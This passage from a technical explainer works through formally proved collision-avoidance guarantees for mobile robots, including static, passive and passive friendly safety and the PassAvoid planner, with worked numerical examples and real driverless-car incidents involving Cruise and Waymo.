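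Mitsch and colleagues calculate the distance for five robots. The table splits their results into the two terms.

| s (m/s) | A (m/s²) | b (m/s²) | ε (s) | To stop (m) | For reacting late (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.103 | 0.603 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.420 | 1.420 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.077 | 0.327 |
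| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.158 | 0.658 |

Better brakes reduce both terms, while a stronger motor increases only the reaction term. The reaction term is small in all five cases because these robots react quickly. If the robot in the top row took half a second to react, it would need 1.75 m, including 1.25 m because of the delay. At road speed, even a short delay adds metres. The vehicle in the narrow lane, which drove at 10 m/s and braked at 5 m/s², needed 10 m to stop with no delay. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², it needs about 12.9 m.

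The test does not use the radius or the turn rate, so its result is the same for every curve. The original algorithm measures the free distance along the arc, so it can ignore a wall that the arc does not meet. This test treats a wall beside or behind the robot the same as one in front, which slows the robot in corridors.

### Measuring distance with a square

The ordinary distance between two points is the square root of a sum of squares, which makes the proof's arithmetic harder. The maximum norm, ‖p − o‖∞, is the larger of the two differences |p_x − o_x| and |p_y − o_y|. An obstacle 0.5 m east and 0.5 m north of the vehicle is about 0.71 m away by ordinary distance but 0.5 m away in the maximum norm.

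The maximum norm is never larger than the ordinary distance, so a robot that passes the test with it is at least the required distance from the obstacle. Using this norm can only make the robot more cautious, by increasing the required distance by a factor of at most √2. If the axes of the map run east and north, the indoor robot may accelerate when an obstacle due north is 0.61 m away, but an obstacle to the north-east must be more than 0.85 m away.

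Only one of the two differences has to exceed the required distance. The 2013 paper by Mitsch and colleagues has "both" here, which the 2017 version corrects to "either". If both had to exceed that distance, a robot could not accelerate towards a wall due north, even from a kilometre away, because the east–west difference would be zero.

### The proof of static safety

Theorem 1 of Mitsch and colleagues states that a robot which follows this model never collides with a stationary obstacle. It assumes that the robot starts at rest, that it isn't touching the obstacle, that r is not zero and that d has length 1. The bounds must also make sense, for example b > 0. The proof uses loop induction with the invariant

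‖p − o‖ > s²/(2b)

In words, the robot is always farther from the obstacle than its braking distance. This is essentially the condition from Fox and colleagues' original algorithm. It must hold at every moment, and a controller has to add the reaction term to keep it true until the next decision.

Two of the three claims in the induction are easy to prove. The speed is zero at the start, so the invariant only requires that the robot isn't touching the obstacle. Whenever the invariant holds, there is no contact, because s²/(2b) is never negative. The third claim, that each of the controller's options preserves the invariant, is harder to prove.

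If the robot stays stopped, nothing changes. If it brakes for t seconds, it travels st − bt²/2, and its braking distance shrinks by the same amount. For example, the indoor robot moving at 1 m/s, 0.6 m from a wall, needs 0.5 m to stop and has 0.1 m to spare. After braking for 0.4 seconds, it has driven 0.32 m and slowed to 0.6 m/s. It is then 0.28 m from the wall and needs 0.18 m to stop, so it still has 0.1 m to spare.

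If the robot accelerates for t seconds, it travels st + At²/2 and then needs another (s + At)²/(2b) to stop. The sum equals the right-hand side of the test with t in place of ε. It grows with t, and t is at most ε, so a robot that passed the test still has room to stop whenever the controller next runs.

All of this assumes a straight drive towards the obstacle. The robot in the model drives on arcs, and the proof has to cover every one of them without solving the equations of motion. It does so by enclosing the robot in a square. After t seconds with acceleration a, the robot satisfies

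−t(s − at/2) ≤ p_x − old(p_x) ≤ t(s − at/2)

and the same for p_y. Here old(p_x) is the value of p_x when the motion began, and s is the current speed. The expression s − at/2 is the average of the speeds at the beginning and the end, so t(s − at/2) is the length of the path driven so far. The formula therefore confines the robot to a square around its starting point that reaches one path length in each direction.

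To prove that the robot never leaves the square, it is enough to compare rates of change. The bound t(s − at/2) grows at the rate

(s − at/2) + t(a − a/2) = s

while p_x changes at the rate s·d_x. Since d has length 1, d_x lies between −1 and 1, so p_x can't outrun the bound. The prover first establishes, as separate differential invariants, that time does not run backwards, that d keeps length 1 and that the speed is old(s) + at.

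The argument does not depend on the turn rate, so it holds for every arc. A path of a given length gets farthest from its starting point when it is straight, so a distance that is safe for a robot driving straight at a wall is also safe for one that curves on the way.

The square also shows why a large gap along one axis is enough. Suppose the east–west gap is greater than the braking distance. While the robot brakes, the gap shrinks by at most the length of the path, and the braking distance shrinks by exactly that length, so the gap remains greater. The same reasoning fails for the ordinary distance, because the corners of the square are √2 times as far from its centre as the sides. Mitsch and colleagues use the ordinary distance when they introduce the invariant, but their summary of all the invariants uses the maximum norm, which the argument with the square requires.

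The human-written part of the proof is a 12-line script, mostly hints about invariants. KeYmaera X expanded it into 30,355 steps in 89 seconds, 74 of them spent on quantifier elimination. In 2013, the team still used KeYmaera and treated stationary obstacles only as the special case V = 0. At that time, 85% of the proof steps were automatic, and most of the rest were simple rearrangements of formulas.

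The bound is larger than necessary when the robot turns sharply. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of a robot driving around a circle with a circumference of 2 m, at a constant 4 m/s and with a reaction time of one second. It goes round twice before the controller can react, so the reaction term requires 4 m, although the robot is never more than 0.64 m from where it started. They therefore proved another version of the controller safe, for robots that can sense in every direction. This version also lets the robot accelerate if the obstacle is far enough from the robot's circle. A stationary obstacle only has to be off the circle. In the model a millimetre is enough, though no real robot can steer or measure that precisely.

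## What must change when the obstacles move?

When obstacles can move, a vehicle's safe distance must also include how far an obstacle can travel while the vehicle is stopping. For the indoor robot that drives at 1 m/s, obstacles with a top speed of 1 m/s increase the required distance from 0.6 m to 1.7 m. A robot that keeps this distance is passively safe, which means that nothing touches it while it is moving.

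### An obstacle with only a speed limit

Mitsch and colleagues use the obstacle from the first example of a hybrid program. This obstacle can change its velocity instantly but never exceeds the speed V. Its position follows o′ = v, so it cannot jump, but it follows no predicted path and need not avoid the robot.

The model assumes so little about how obstacles move that one proof covers a hesitant pedestrian, a dog, a runaway trolley and another robot with faulty software, as long as none of them exceeds V. Mitsch and colleagues add that the proof must therefore also cover unusual cases, such as an obstacle that stops suddenly just ahead of the robot.

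The disadvantage is that the robot cannot benefit from predictable behaviour. It must keep as far from someone walking away as from someone walking towards it, since in the model either could turn round instantly.

Such assumptions are still common. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also assumes that obstacles do not yield to the robot and that the inputs driving their motion stay within a fixed set.

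### The passive safety distance

Suppose, as in the static case, that the controller has just decided to accelerate. The robot speeds up for ε seconds, reaches the speed s + Aε, and then needs (s + Aε)/b seconds to stop. In the worst case, the obstacle comes straight at the robot at speed V during all of this time and covers

V(ε + (s + Aε)/b)

Adding this to the static distance gives the full test for passive safety:

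‖p − o‖∞ > s²/(2b) + Vs/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V))

The indoor robot takes 0.05 + 1.05 = 1.1 seconds to stop, so with V = 1 m/s an obstacle can come 1.1 m closer in that time. This increases the required distance from 0.6025 m to 1.7025 m. When V = 0, the test is the same as the static one. With no reaction time, the required distance is s²/(2b) + Vs/b, which gives the 20 m that the vehicle in the narrow lane needed to be passively safe from the tractor.

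The table applies the formula to the five robots from the static case, with the obstacle speeds that Mitsch and colleagues chose for them.

| s (m/s) | A (m/s²) | b (m/s²) | V (m/s) | ε (s) | Static distance (m) | Obstacle's approach (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.603 | 1.100 | 1.703 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.275 | 0.525 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.420 | 2.400 | 3.820 |
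| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.327 | 0.575 | 0.902 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.658 | 2.300 | 2.958 |

The obstacle accounts for more than half of the total in every row. While the robot brakes, its average speed is s/2, but the obstacle may keep moving at V. If the reaction time is short, the obstacle therefore contributes more than the robot whenever s is less than 2V.

A slow reaction also adds more to the required distance when obstacles move. If the indoor robot took half a second to react, it would need 3.75 m, compared with 1.75 m for stationary obstacles. Mitsch and colleagues give RoboCup, a robot football competition, as an example, because the ball and the other robots are fast and some sensor data arrives slowly over a network.

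The formula can also be solved for speed. If the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, as in a corridor, the indoor robot may accelerate at speeds up to 1.48 m/s when obstacles are stationary, but only up to 0.77 m/s when they can move. At 0.25 m, as in a doorway, the limit is 0.61 m/s when obstacles are stationary and 0.13 m/s when they can move.

(The tables that Mitsch and colleagues printed for moving obstacles contain errors. The distances repeat the static ones, 0.61 m for the indoor robot, two of the corridor speeds have changed places, and one robot supposedly passes a doorway at 1 m/s although the formula does not even let it set off.)

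### Choosing V

If V is too low, the theorem no longer applies, and what happens depends on how far V is from the obstacle's true speed. Suppose the indoor robot assumes V = 1 m/s and accelerates when a person is just over 1.7 m away. If the person comes straight at it at 1.2 m/s, they touch when the robot has slowed to about 0.17 m/s. A cyclist coming at 4 m/s would reach the robot after about a third of a second, while it is still moving at 0.75 m/s.

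No maximum speed V is certain for people in a public place. Mitsch and colleagues suggest that V could come from statistics, for example an interval of two standard deviations around the average speed of obstacles. The guarantee then becomes a probability of safety. If speeds followed a normal distribution, about 23 of every 1,000 passers-by would move faster than the upper end of that interval. Most of them would never run at the robot at the worst possible moment, so the collision rate would be much lower, but the proof doesn't quantify it.

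Another approach is to estimate the limits while driving. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026) does this with a sliding window of observations, and shows that with high probability the estimated limits are at least as large as the true ones. This guarantee is also probabilistic, and it relies on an obstacle's past behaviour to limit its future behaviour, even though a person who has been strolling for the last ten seconds may start to run.

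### The proof of passive safety

Theorem 2 of Mitsch and colleagues states that a robot which follows this model never collides with a stationary or moving obstacle while driving. The proof uses loop induction with the invariant

s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > s²/(2b) + Vs/b

Under this invariant, a moving robot is always farther from the obstacle than its braking distance plus the distance the obstacle can cover while the robot brakes. As in the static proof, the invariant holds at the start and implies safety, so the remaining step is to show that each of the controller's three options preserves it.

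If the robot stays stopped, s is zero and the invariant is true wherever the obstacle goes, even if it runs into the robot.

If the robot brakes for t seconds, its braking distance again shrinks by exactly the distance it travels. Its speed falls by bt, so the term Vs/b shrinks by Vt, which is the farthest the obstacle can move in that time. Suppose the indoor robot is driving at 1 m/s and a person is 1.6 m away. The invariant requires 1.5 m, which leaves 0.1 m to spare. After 0.4 seconds of braking, the robot has driven 0.32 m and the person has come at most 0.4 m closer, so they are still at least 0.88 m apart. The robot has slowed to 0.6 m/s and now needs 0.78 m, so it still has at least 0.1 m to spare.

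If the robot accelerates for t seconds, the gap shrinks by at most st + At²/2 + Vt, and the invariant then requires a gap of (s + At)²/(2b) + V(s + At)/b. These two expressions add up to the right-hand side of the test with t in place of ε. As in the static case, a robot that passed the test therefore satisfies the invariant throughout the cycle.

Curved paths need only one addition to the static proof, which enclosed the robot in a square. The obstacle gets a square too, described by

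−tV ≤ o_x − old(o_x) ≤ tV

and the same for o_y. Along each axis, the gap can therefore shrink by no more than the length of the robot's path plus tV. The human-written script is 12 lines long, as it was for static safety, but KeYmaera X took 268 seconds to check the proof instead of 89.

### The old path as a fallback

If no new curve passes the test, because an obstacle has come closer or the robot has sped up, the robot brakes along its current curve. The invariant ensures that it has enough room to do so.

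Suppose a person is 1.75 m away and the indoor robot, at 1 m/s, passes the test and accelerates. In the worst case, 0.05 seconds later it is driving at 1.05 m/s and the gap is 1.65 m. The robot would need 1.81 m to accelerate again, so every new curve fails the test, but it needs only 1.60 m to brake. If it brakes now, it stops with almost 5 cm left between them, even if the person keeps coming.

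The nearest person may have changed since the last test. That makes no difference if the sensors detected everybody, because anyone else was at least 1.75 m away at that test and cannot have moved faster than V since, so the controller does not have to remember which obstacle it tested.

### From the 2013 paper to the 2017 paper

Mitsch and colleagues presented the first of these proofs in Berlin in June 2013. They proved passive safety and passive friendly safety, and showed that passive safety can also allow for limited errors in position and braking. The robot in that paper could already choose any acceleration between −b and A, but its distance test always assumed A. *Formally verifying navigation safety for ground robots* (2016), a separate conference paper on the same problem, also used KeYmaera to prove passive and passive friendly safety among stationary and moving obstacles.

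The 2017 paper added passive orientation safety, an allowance for errors in measured speed, proofs that the robot can reach a goal, and the four extensions described below. In a May 2016 preprint, Mitsch and colleagues did all the proofs in KeYmaera. By 2017 they had redone all but one in KeYmaera X, where the correctness of a proof depends on a much smaller part of the prover's code.

### Testing the acceleration that the robot chooses

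The controller in Theorem 2 can only accelerate fully or brake fully. Theorem 5 covers a robot that picks any acceleration a between −b and A and tests that one. If the robot will not stop within the cycle, a simply replaces A, and the required distance is

s²/(2b) + Vs/b + (a/b + 1)(aε²/2 + ε(s + V))

At 1 m/s, the indoor robot needs 1.70 m of clearance to accelerate fully and 1.60 m to coast. For full braking, the last term is zero, so the robot needs only the 1.50 m required by the invariant. In the fallback example, with 1.65 m left at 1.05 m/s, braking at 0.55 m/s² is enough for the next cycle.

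A robot that stops before the cycle ends needs a different formula, because the one above would let its speed fall below zero. Suppose a robot with an unusually long reaction time of four seconds is driving at 1 m/s towards a wall. It can brake at 1 m/s² but chooses to brake at 0.5 m/s². It needs two seconds and 1 m to stop. The formula, however, describes a robot that then reverses for two more seconds and is back where it started at the end of the cycle. The resulting distance is 0.5 m, so a wall 0.6 m away would pass the test and the robot would hit it. The correct distance in this case is

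−s²/(2a) − Vs/a

Since a is negative, both terms are positive. They are the distances the robot and the obstacle can cover in the −s/a seconds before the robot stops. For the wall, this gives 1 m.

### Obstacles that turn between decisions

In the model for Theorem 2, the obstacle chooses a new velocity only when the robot's controller also runs. Real people don't wait for the robot's clock. Theorem 9 removes this restriction by placing the obstacle's decisions in a loop of their own:

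(ctrl_r; t := 0; (ctrl_o; plant)∗)∗

Here ctrl_r is the robot's controller and ctrl_o is the obstacle's. The obstacle can now change direction any number of times before the robot reacts, but the robot's controller still runs at least once every ε seconds.

The distance test stays the same because it depends only on how far the obstacle can get. An obstacle that moves at V or slower for t seconds ends at most Vt from where it began, however often it turns. The proof script grows from 12 lines to 42 because the inner loop needs its own invariant.

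### A speed limit for each obstacle

With a single V, the fastest kind of obstacle determines the distance the robot must keep from every obstacle. If the indoor robot works in a yard where people cycle at up to 4 m/s, it may accelerate only when it is more than 5.0 m from a flowerpot, even though 0.6 m would be enough for an obstacle that never moves.

In Theorem 10, each obstacle i has its own position o(i), velocity v(i) and maximum speed V(i). The controller must pass the test for every obstacle, using that obstacle's V(i), so the robot keeps 5.0 m from cyclists, 1.7 m from people who move at up to 1 m/s, and 0.6 m from flowerpots.

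Ordinary dL has a fixed list of variables, so it cannot express this for an unknown number of obstacles. Mitsch and colleagues therefore use quantified differential dynamic logic, an extension in which a formula can begin with "for all obstacles i". All obstacles then move at once, each according to its own equation. KeYmaera X did not support this logic, so Theorem 10 is the only theorem whose proof exists only in KeYmaera.

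The earlier models used a single arbitrary obstacle to represent all the others, while this one follows each obstacle separately. To benefit from this, a real robot has to recognize what kind of obstacle each one is. If its software mistakes a crouching child for a flowerpot, it sets the child's speed limit, V(i), to zero, and the theorem doesn't apply to that child. These limits also stay fixed throughout a run, so a parked car that may drive off needs a limit above zero.

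### Sharp turns

Theorem 13 covers the version of the controller that makes allowance for sharp turns. It adds a second test, which measures the distance from the obstacle to the robot's circle. If the circle has the centre c and the radius |r|, that distance is the difference between |r| and ‖o − c‖. The robot may choose the curve if

| |r| − ‖o − c‖ | > V(ε + (s + aε)/b)

The right-hand side is the farthest the obstacle can move before the robot stops. If the robot stops within the cycle, this distance is −Vs/a. The robot's own path length does not appear because the robot stays on the circle while it accelerates and brakes. If the obstacle cannot reach the circle before the robot stops, the two cannot collide while the robot is moving.

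Suppose the indoor robot turns left on a circle with a radius of 0.5 m, and a person stands 1.3 m to its right. The ordinary test fails because it requires a distance of 1.7 m. But the person is also 1.3 m from the circle, and the new test requires only 1.1 m, so the robot may accelerate.

On wide curves the new test can be the stricter one. If the radius is 10 m and the person is 2.5 m straight ahead, the distance to the circle is only about 0.3 m. The new test fails, although the robot could easily stop in time. The controller therefore accepts a curve if it passes either test, and the invariant has two matching alternatives:

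s > 0 → (‖p − o‖∞ > s²/(2b) + Vs/b or | |r| − ‖o − c‖ | > Vs/b)

(The printed version omits Vs/b from the first alternative, but without it, braking would not preserve the invariant when an obstacle approaches.)

This version also lets a stopped robot turn to face the opposite way. It requires sensors that cover all directions, because a tight circle soon takes the robot to places that were beside or behind it when it chose the curve.

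## What if the vehicle stops where others cannot avoid it?

A passively safe vehicle may stop right in front of somebody who can no longer brake in time. Passive friendly safety therefore also requires enough distance for the other party to react and stop. For the indoor robot, among people who move at up to 1 m/s, this raises the required distance from 1.7 m to 2.7 m.

### Room for the other party to brake

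In the fallback example, the robot stopped with almost 5 cm between itself and an approaching person. At 1 m/s, the person covers 5 cm in a twentieth of a second, which is too little time to react, and walks into the robot. Because the robot has already stopped, it still satisfies passive safety. Walking into a small robot may cause only a bruise, but the same rule would let a driverless car stop too close in front of a motorcycle for the rider to avoid it.

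Suppose the other party moves at its top speed V, takes τ seconds to react and then brakes at b_o. It travels τV before it brakes and V²/(2b_o) while it brakes, so the robot has to leave an extra margin of

V²/(2b_o) + τV

A person with V = 1 m/s, b_o = 1 m/s² and τ = 0.5 seconds needs half a metre for each term. The robot's full test becomes

‖p − o‖∞ > s²/(2b) + Vs/b + V²/(2b_o) + τV + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V))

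For the indoor robot at 1 m/s, the right-hand side is 1.7025 + 1 = 2.7025 m. Suppose the person is 2.8 m away when the robot passes this test and accelerates. The robot starts to brake 0.05 seconds later and needs another 1.05 seconds to stop. By the time it stops, it has driven 0.60 m and the person has walked 1.10 m towards it, so they are 1.10 m apart. The person walks on for half a second, slows down over the next half metre, and stops about 10 cm from the robot.

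The extra margin depends only on the other party, so it doesn't shrink when the robot slows down. The indoor robot may start moving only if the nearest person is more than 1.10 m away. With somebody 1.25 m away, it may accelerate at speeds up to 0.77 m/s under passive safety, but only up to 0.13 m/s under passive friendly safety.

The table applies the test to the indoor robot at 1 m/s. The first row continues the example, and the other rows use rough, illustrative values.

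| Obstacle | V (m/s) | b_o (m/s²) | τ (s) | Passive distance (m) | Extra margin (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Cyclist | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Car in town | 14 | 5 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 40.6 | 56.6 |
| Train | 30 | 1 | 2 | 33.6 | 510.0 | 543.6 |

The margin grows so quickly because the obstacle's braking distance depends on the square of V. The margin also depends on the obstacle's braking power, b_o, and its reaction time, τ. The robot cannot measure either in advance, so the cautious choice is to assume a low b_o and a high τ.

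### A box for the robot and a diamond for the obstacle

Theorem 3 of Mitsch and colleagues states that a robot with this test is passively friendly. Write m for the extra margin and v for the obstacle's speed. Leaving out some conditions that carry the obstacle's speed and direction from one model to another, the theorem puts this formula inside a box, so that it holds after every run of the robot's model:

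(s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > m) ∧ (‖p − o‖ > m → ⟨obstacle⟩(‖p − o‖ > 0 ∧ v = 0))

The part of the formula before ∧ ("and") requires a moving robot to be more than m from the obstacle. The part after it requires that an obstacle more than m away have at least one way to stop without touching the robot.

The obstacle gets a diamond because the robot doesn't control it. A box would require that the obstacle never hit the robot, whatever the obstacle does, and a person who keeps walking could violate that. A diamond would be too weak for the robot, because it would be true even if the robot had a safe option but took an unsafe one.

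The obstacle also moves differently in the two parts of the proof. While the robot is driving, the obstacle can change its velocity instantly, as in the proof of passive safety. Such an obstacle could always avoid a collision by stopping instantly, so proving that it can stop would not show that a real car can. For the diamond, Mitsch and colleagues therefore use an obstacle whose velocity changes gradually. It chooses an acceleration, keeps it for up to τ seconds, and then chooses again.

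The robot's part of the proof closely follows the one for passive safety. In the 2013 version, the invariant is that a moving robot is farther from the obstacle than

s²/(2b) + Vs/b + m

As before, braking reduces the first two terms by at least as much as it reduces the gap. Since m is constant, the gap still includes m when the robot stops.

The obstacle's part needs a different kind of induction, called loop convergence. An invariant only shows that something stays true, but here the loop has to get somewhere, namely to a standstill. The proof counts the braking steps that remain. Each full step lasts τ seconds and takes τb_o off the obstacle's speed, so n steps are enough if

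v − nτb_o ≤ 0

It then suffices to show that, whenever n steps are enough, the obstacle can take one step after which n − 1 are enough, and that the remaining gap stays larger than v²/(2b_o), the distance the obstacle still needs to brake.

In the example, the person has reacted and is approaching the stopped robot at 1 m/s from 0.60 m away. Each step reduces their speed by 0.5 m/s, so they stop in two steps. The first covers 0.375 m and leaves a gap of 0.22 m. The second covers 0.125 m, leaving the person about 10 cm from the robot.

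(The printed model limits the obstacle's speed but not its braking. An obstacle with unlimited brakes could stop within any distance, so the diamond statement by itself would be true without the margin. The margin matters because the proof uses braking at b_o to show that the obstacle can stop. The printed starting condition also omits that the robot is at rest. Without this, the robot could start too fast to stop in time.)

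### After the vehicle has stopped

The condition "s ≠ 0" means that the robot must keep the margin only while it is moving. Without such a limit, anyone could make a parked robot count as unsafe by walking up to it. But the theorem therefore restricts only how close the robot can be to an obstacle when it stops, not where it stops.

The example of a railway track led Maček and colleagues to propose passive friendly safety. With the values in the table, the robot is allowed to stop on the track if the train is 600 m away, because the train needs only 510 m to stop. But if the track curves and the driver first sees the robot from 300 m, the train travels 60 m before the driver reacts, brakes over the remaining 240 m, and hits the robot at about 20 m/s. The theorem still holds, because the robot left enough room when it stopped. It also doesn't cover a train that arrives an hour later.

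The other party also has to cooperate. Maček and colleagues require only that the colliding object could have stopped "had it wanted to". Mitsch and colleagues add in a footnote to the 2013 paper that an obstacle that decides not to stop is to blame, and that the robot still counts as safe. That seems fair for a driver who sees a stopped robot and drives into it, but less so for one who never had a chance to see it, for instance because the robot is dark grey and has stopped at night without lights. The reaction time τ covers a slow driver only if it runs from the moment the driver needs to react.

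In the 2017 model the obstacle brakes in a straight line, whereas in the 2013 model it could also choose a new direction. Mitsch and colleagues fixed the direction so that the robot cannot rely on others to swerve. At an intersection, for example, other cars should not have to change lanes because of it. This makes the guarantee more demanding for the robot, though a real driver may still steer. Neither model includes a third party, so the guarantee leaves a lorry enough room to brake hard for the robot but does not cover a vehicle following the lorry.

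### Minimal risk conditions

Engineers of driverless cars have a less mathematical notion of where a vehicle should end up when its trip cannot or should not continue. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls it a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the situation, a car may reach it by stopping in its lane or by getting out of traffic first.

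The definition specifies no distance and includes no guarantee for any particular road user. It also leaves open whether a car stops in its lane, where it obstructs others, or pulls over, which requires it to keep moving after something has already gone wrong. The robot in Theorem 3 never faces this choice because its only fallback is to brake on its current curve.

A driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, made this choice badly in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the car's path. According to the prosecutors' account in Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report* (2024), the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but it did not detect her underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 m) when it tried to pull over.

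Cruise had designed its software to respond to a collision with a manoeuvre that minimizes safety risks and other disruption, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator. A later NHTSA summary quotes Cruise as saying that a car might try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The company recalled 950 cars. TTNews' *Cruise Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged* reported that with the new software they remain stationary in a similar case.

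After its first stop, the car violated passive safety by moving while it was touching a person. But a verified controller with no obstacle in its data would also have classified the path as clear and started moving.

### Stopped cars in San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Videos on social media showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

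The cars could still drive. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Each request was cautious, but hundreds of cars made them at once, so a backlog built up and some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

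Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting in congested traffic, so it overstates how often a car blocked a junction.

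The city's figures probably err in the other direction. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Most reports came from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line, and others from 911 calls, fire department leaders and transit operators. The agency says many more incidents went unrecorded because staff put their core duties first. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a bus was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold.

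Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a city hearing in March 2026 at which officials showed video of fire engines and buses behind stopped cars. Waymo apologized. According to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, both sides agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars.

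Similar stops continued in 2026, for other reasons. Heavy traffic after the 4 July fireworks stranded dozens of Waymos in the city's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymos caused traffic jams in November when they couldn't get through flooded streets, and that Waymo paused its service.

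The harm in these cases was delay. A stationary car satisfies passive safety, and if drivers saw it in time to brake, it very likely also left the room that passive friendly safety requires. The ambulance was able to stop, but it needed room to pass, which none of the formulas includes.

### Collisions with stationary driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report certain crashes to NHTSA. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report, from Atlanta in October 2026. A Waymo turning into a one-way street stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way. The truck stopped beside it, then turned, and its trailer hit the Waymo. The Waymo had stopped to yield, as one would want it to, though an ordinary moving car might have been hit too.

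The Machine Record includes two other reports of Waymos hit from behind at red lights. In Scottsdale in June, an SUV crossed two lanes at high speed and hit a waiting Waymo, and the SUV's driver was seriously injured. In Atlanta in September, a car hit a Waymo in a left-turn lane.

A crash in Phoenix on 16 November included the kind of second collision that none of the safety notions covers. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that a speeding oncoming car struck one of two stopped Waymos. The impact pushed the struck Waymo into the next lane, where it hit the other one. The struck Waymo also hit the vehicle behind it. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries.

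Four crashes cannot show how common such collisions are. The natural statistic would be the share of all reported collisions in which the driverless car was stationary. A high share is consistent with passive safety, which permits those collisions, but it doesn't show that the cars were blameless. Suppose a fleet has 100 collisions and its cars were stationary in 50 of them. If the cars then start to stop abruptly for no reason, and other drivers run into them 50 more times, the share rises from 50% to 67% even though the fleet has become more dangerous.

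The share also depends on how much time the cars spend standing still, and taxis are often stopped at lights and kerbs. We also can't tell much about the seconds before a collision from a car's speed on contact, because a Waymo counts as "stationary" whether it had waited at a red light for a minute or braked to a halt half a second before the impact.

To judge fault, an investigator needs to know where and why the car stopped, how hard it braked, and whether the other driver could see it and had room to stop. Much of that information comes from the company that operates the car. Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false report about the 2023 crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

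## What if the vehicle's view, measurements or brakes are imperfect?

A vehicle with limited sensors and unreliable brakes can still be passively safe if its errors have known limits and it keeps a larger distance. The indoor robot, driving at 1 m/s among people who move at up to 1 m/s, needs 1.70 m of clearance to accelerate when its sensors and brakes work perfectly. It needs 1.80 m if its position measurement may be off by 0.1 m, and 3.30 m if its brakes may deliver only half of what the controller commands. Extra distance does not help if the software fails to detect an obstacle at all.

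### Treating the edge of the view as an obstacle

Sensors have a maximum range, and walls and parked cars hide whatever is behind them. Bouraine and colleagues designed a navigation method called PassAvoid for robots with such a limited view. Like the planner of Maček and colleagues, it treats every point on the edge of the visible area as an object that could move in at top speed, so a blind corner slows the robot as much as a person standing there would. The area certain to be free therefore shrinks inwards over time and eventually vanishes. The planner can ignore everything beyond the edge, because an object from farther away would have to cross the edge first.

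### A braking path in reserve

PassAvoid chooses a new acceleration and steering command at fixed intervals. It samples commands and accepts one if the robot would touch nothing during the interval and could then brake to a stop inside the area that is certain to be free. This means the command must not lead to a braking inevitable collision state.

Most methods that sample commands can miss every acceptable one even when some exist. PassAvoid always includes the first piece of a braking path that it has already checked, so its sample contains at least one acceptable command. If the robot follows that piece, the rest of the path remains free and serves as the reserve for the next interval. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a reserve.

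The planner doesn't have to check every possible braking path. If it checks only some of them, it may reject a safe command, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

Bouraine and colleagues tested PassAvoid only in simulation. In the harder of two scenarios, a car-like robot with a view of 80 m drove among 22 discs, each 5 m wide, which moved at up to 15 m/s and did not react to anything around them. The robot had no information about where the discs were heading, and it checked nine braking paths with different steering. Discs hit the robot in some runs, but it was at rest each time. The proof predicts this result, since the simulated discs and brakes behaved as it assumes. The test could therefore have revealed a programming error, but not a wrong assumption about real sensors.

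Checking a single state took 138 milliseconds on average with 22 objects, on a laptop of the time, and each command in the sample needs its own check. Checking ten commands would take about 1.4 seconds, during which a robot moving at 15 m/s travels 21 m. A robot that runs out of time can follow its reserve path, so a slow computer limits its progress but doesn't make it less safe. Bouraine and colleagues acknowledge that PassAvoid, which plans only one interval ahead, sometimes lets the robot end up in a collision it could have avoided.

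### Responsibility for visible obstacles only

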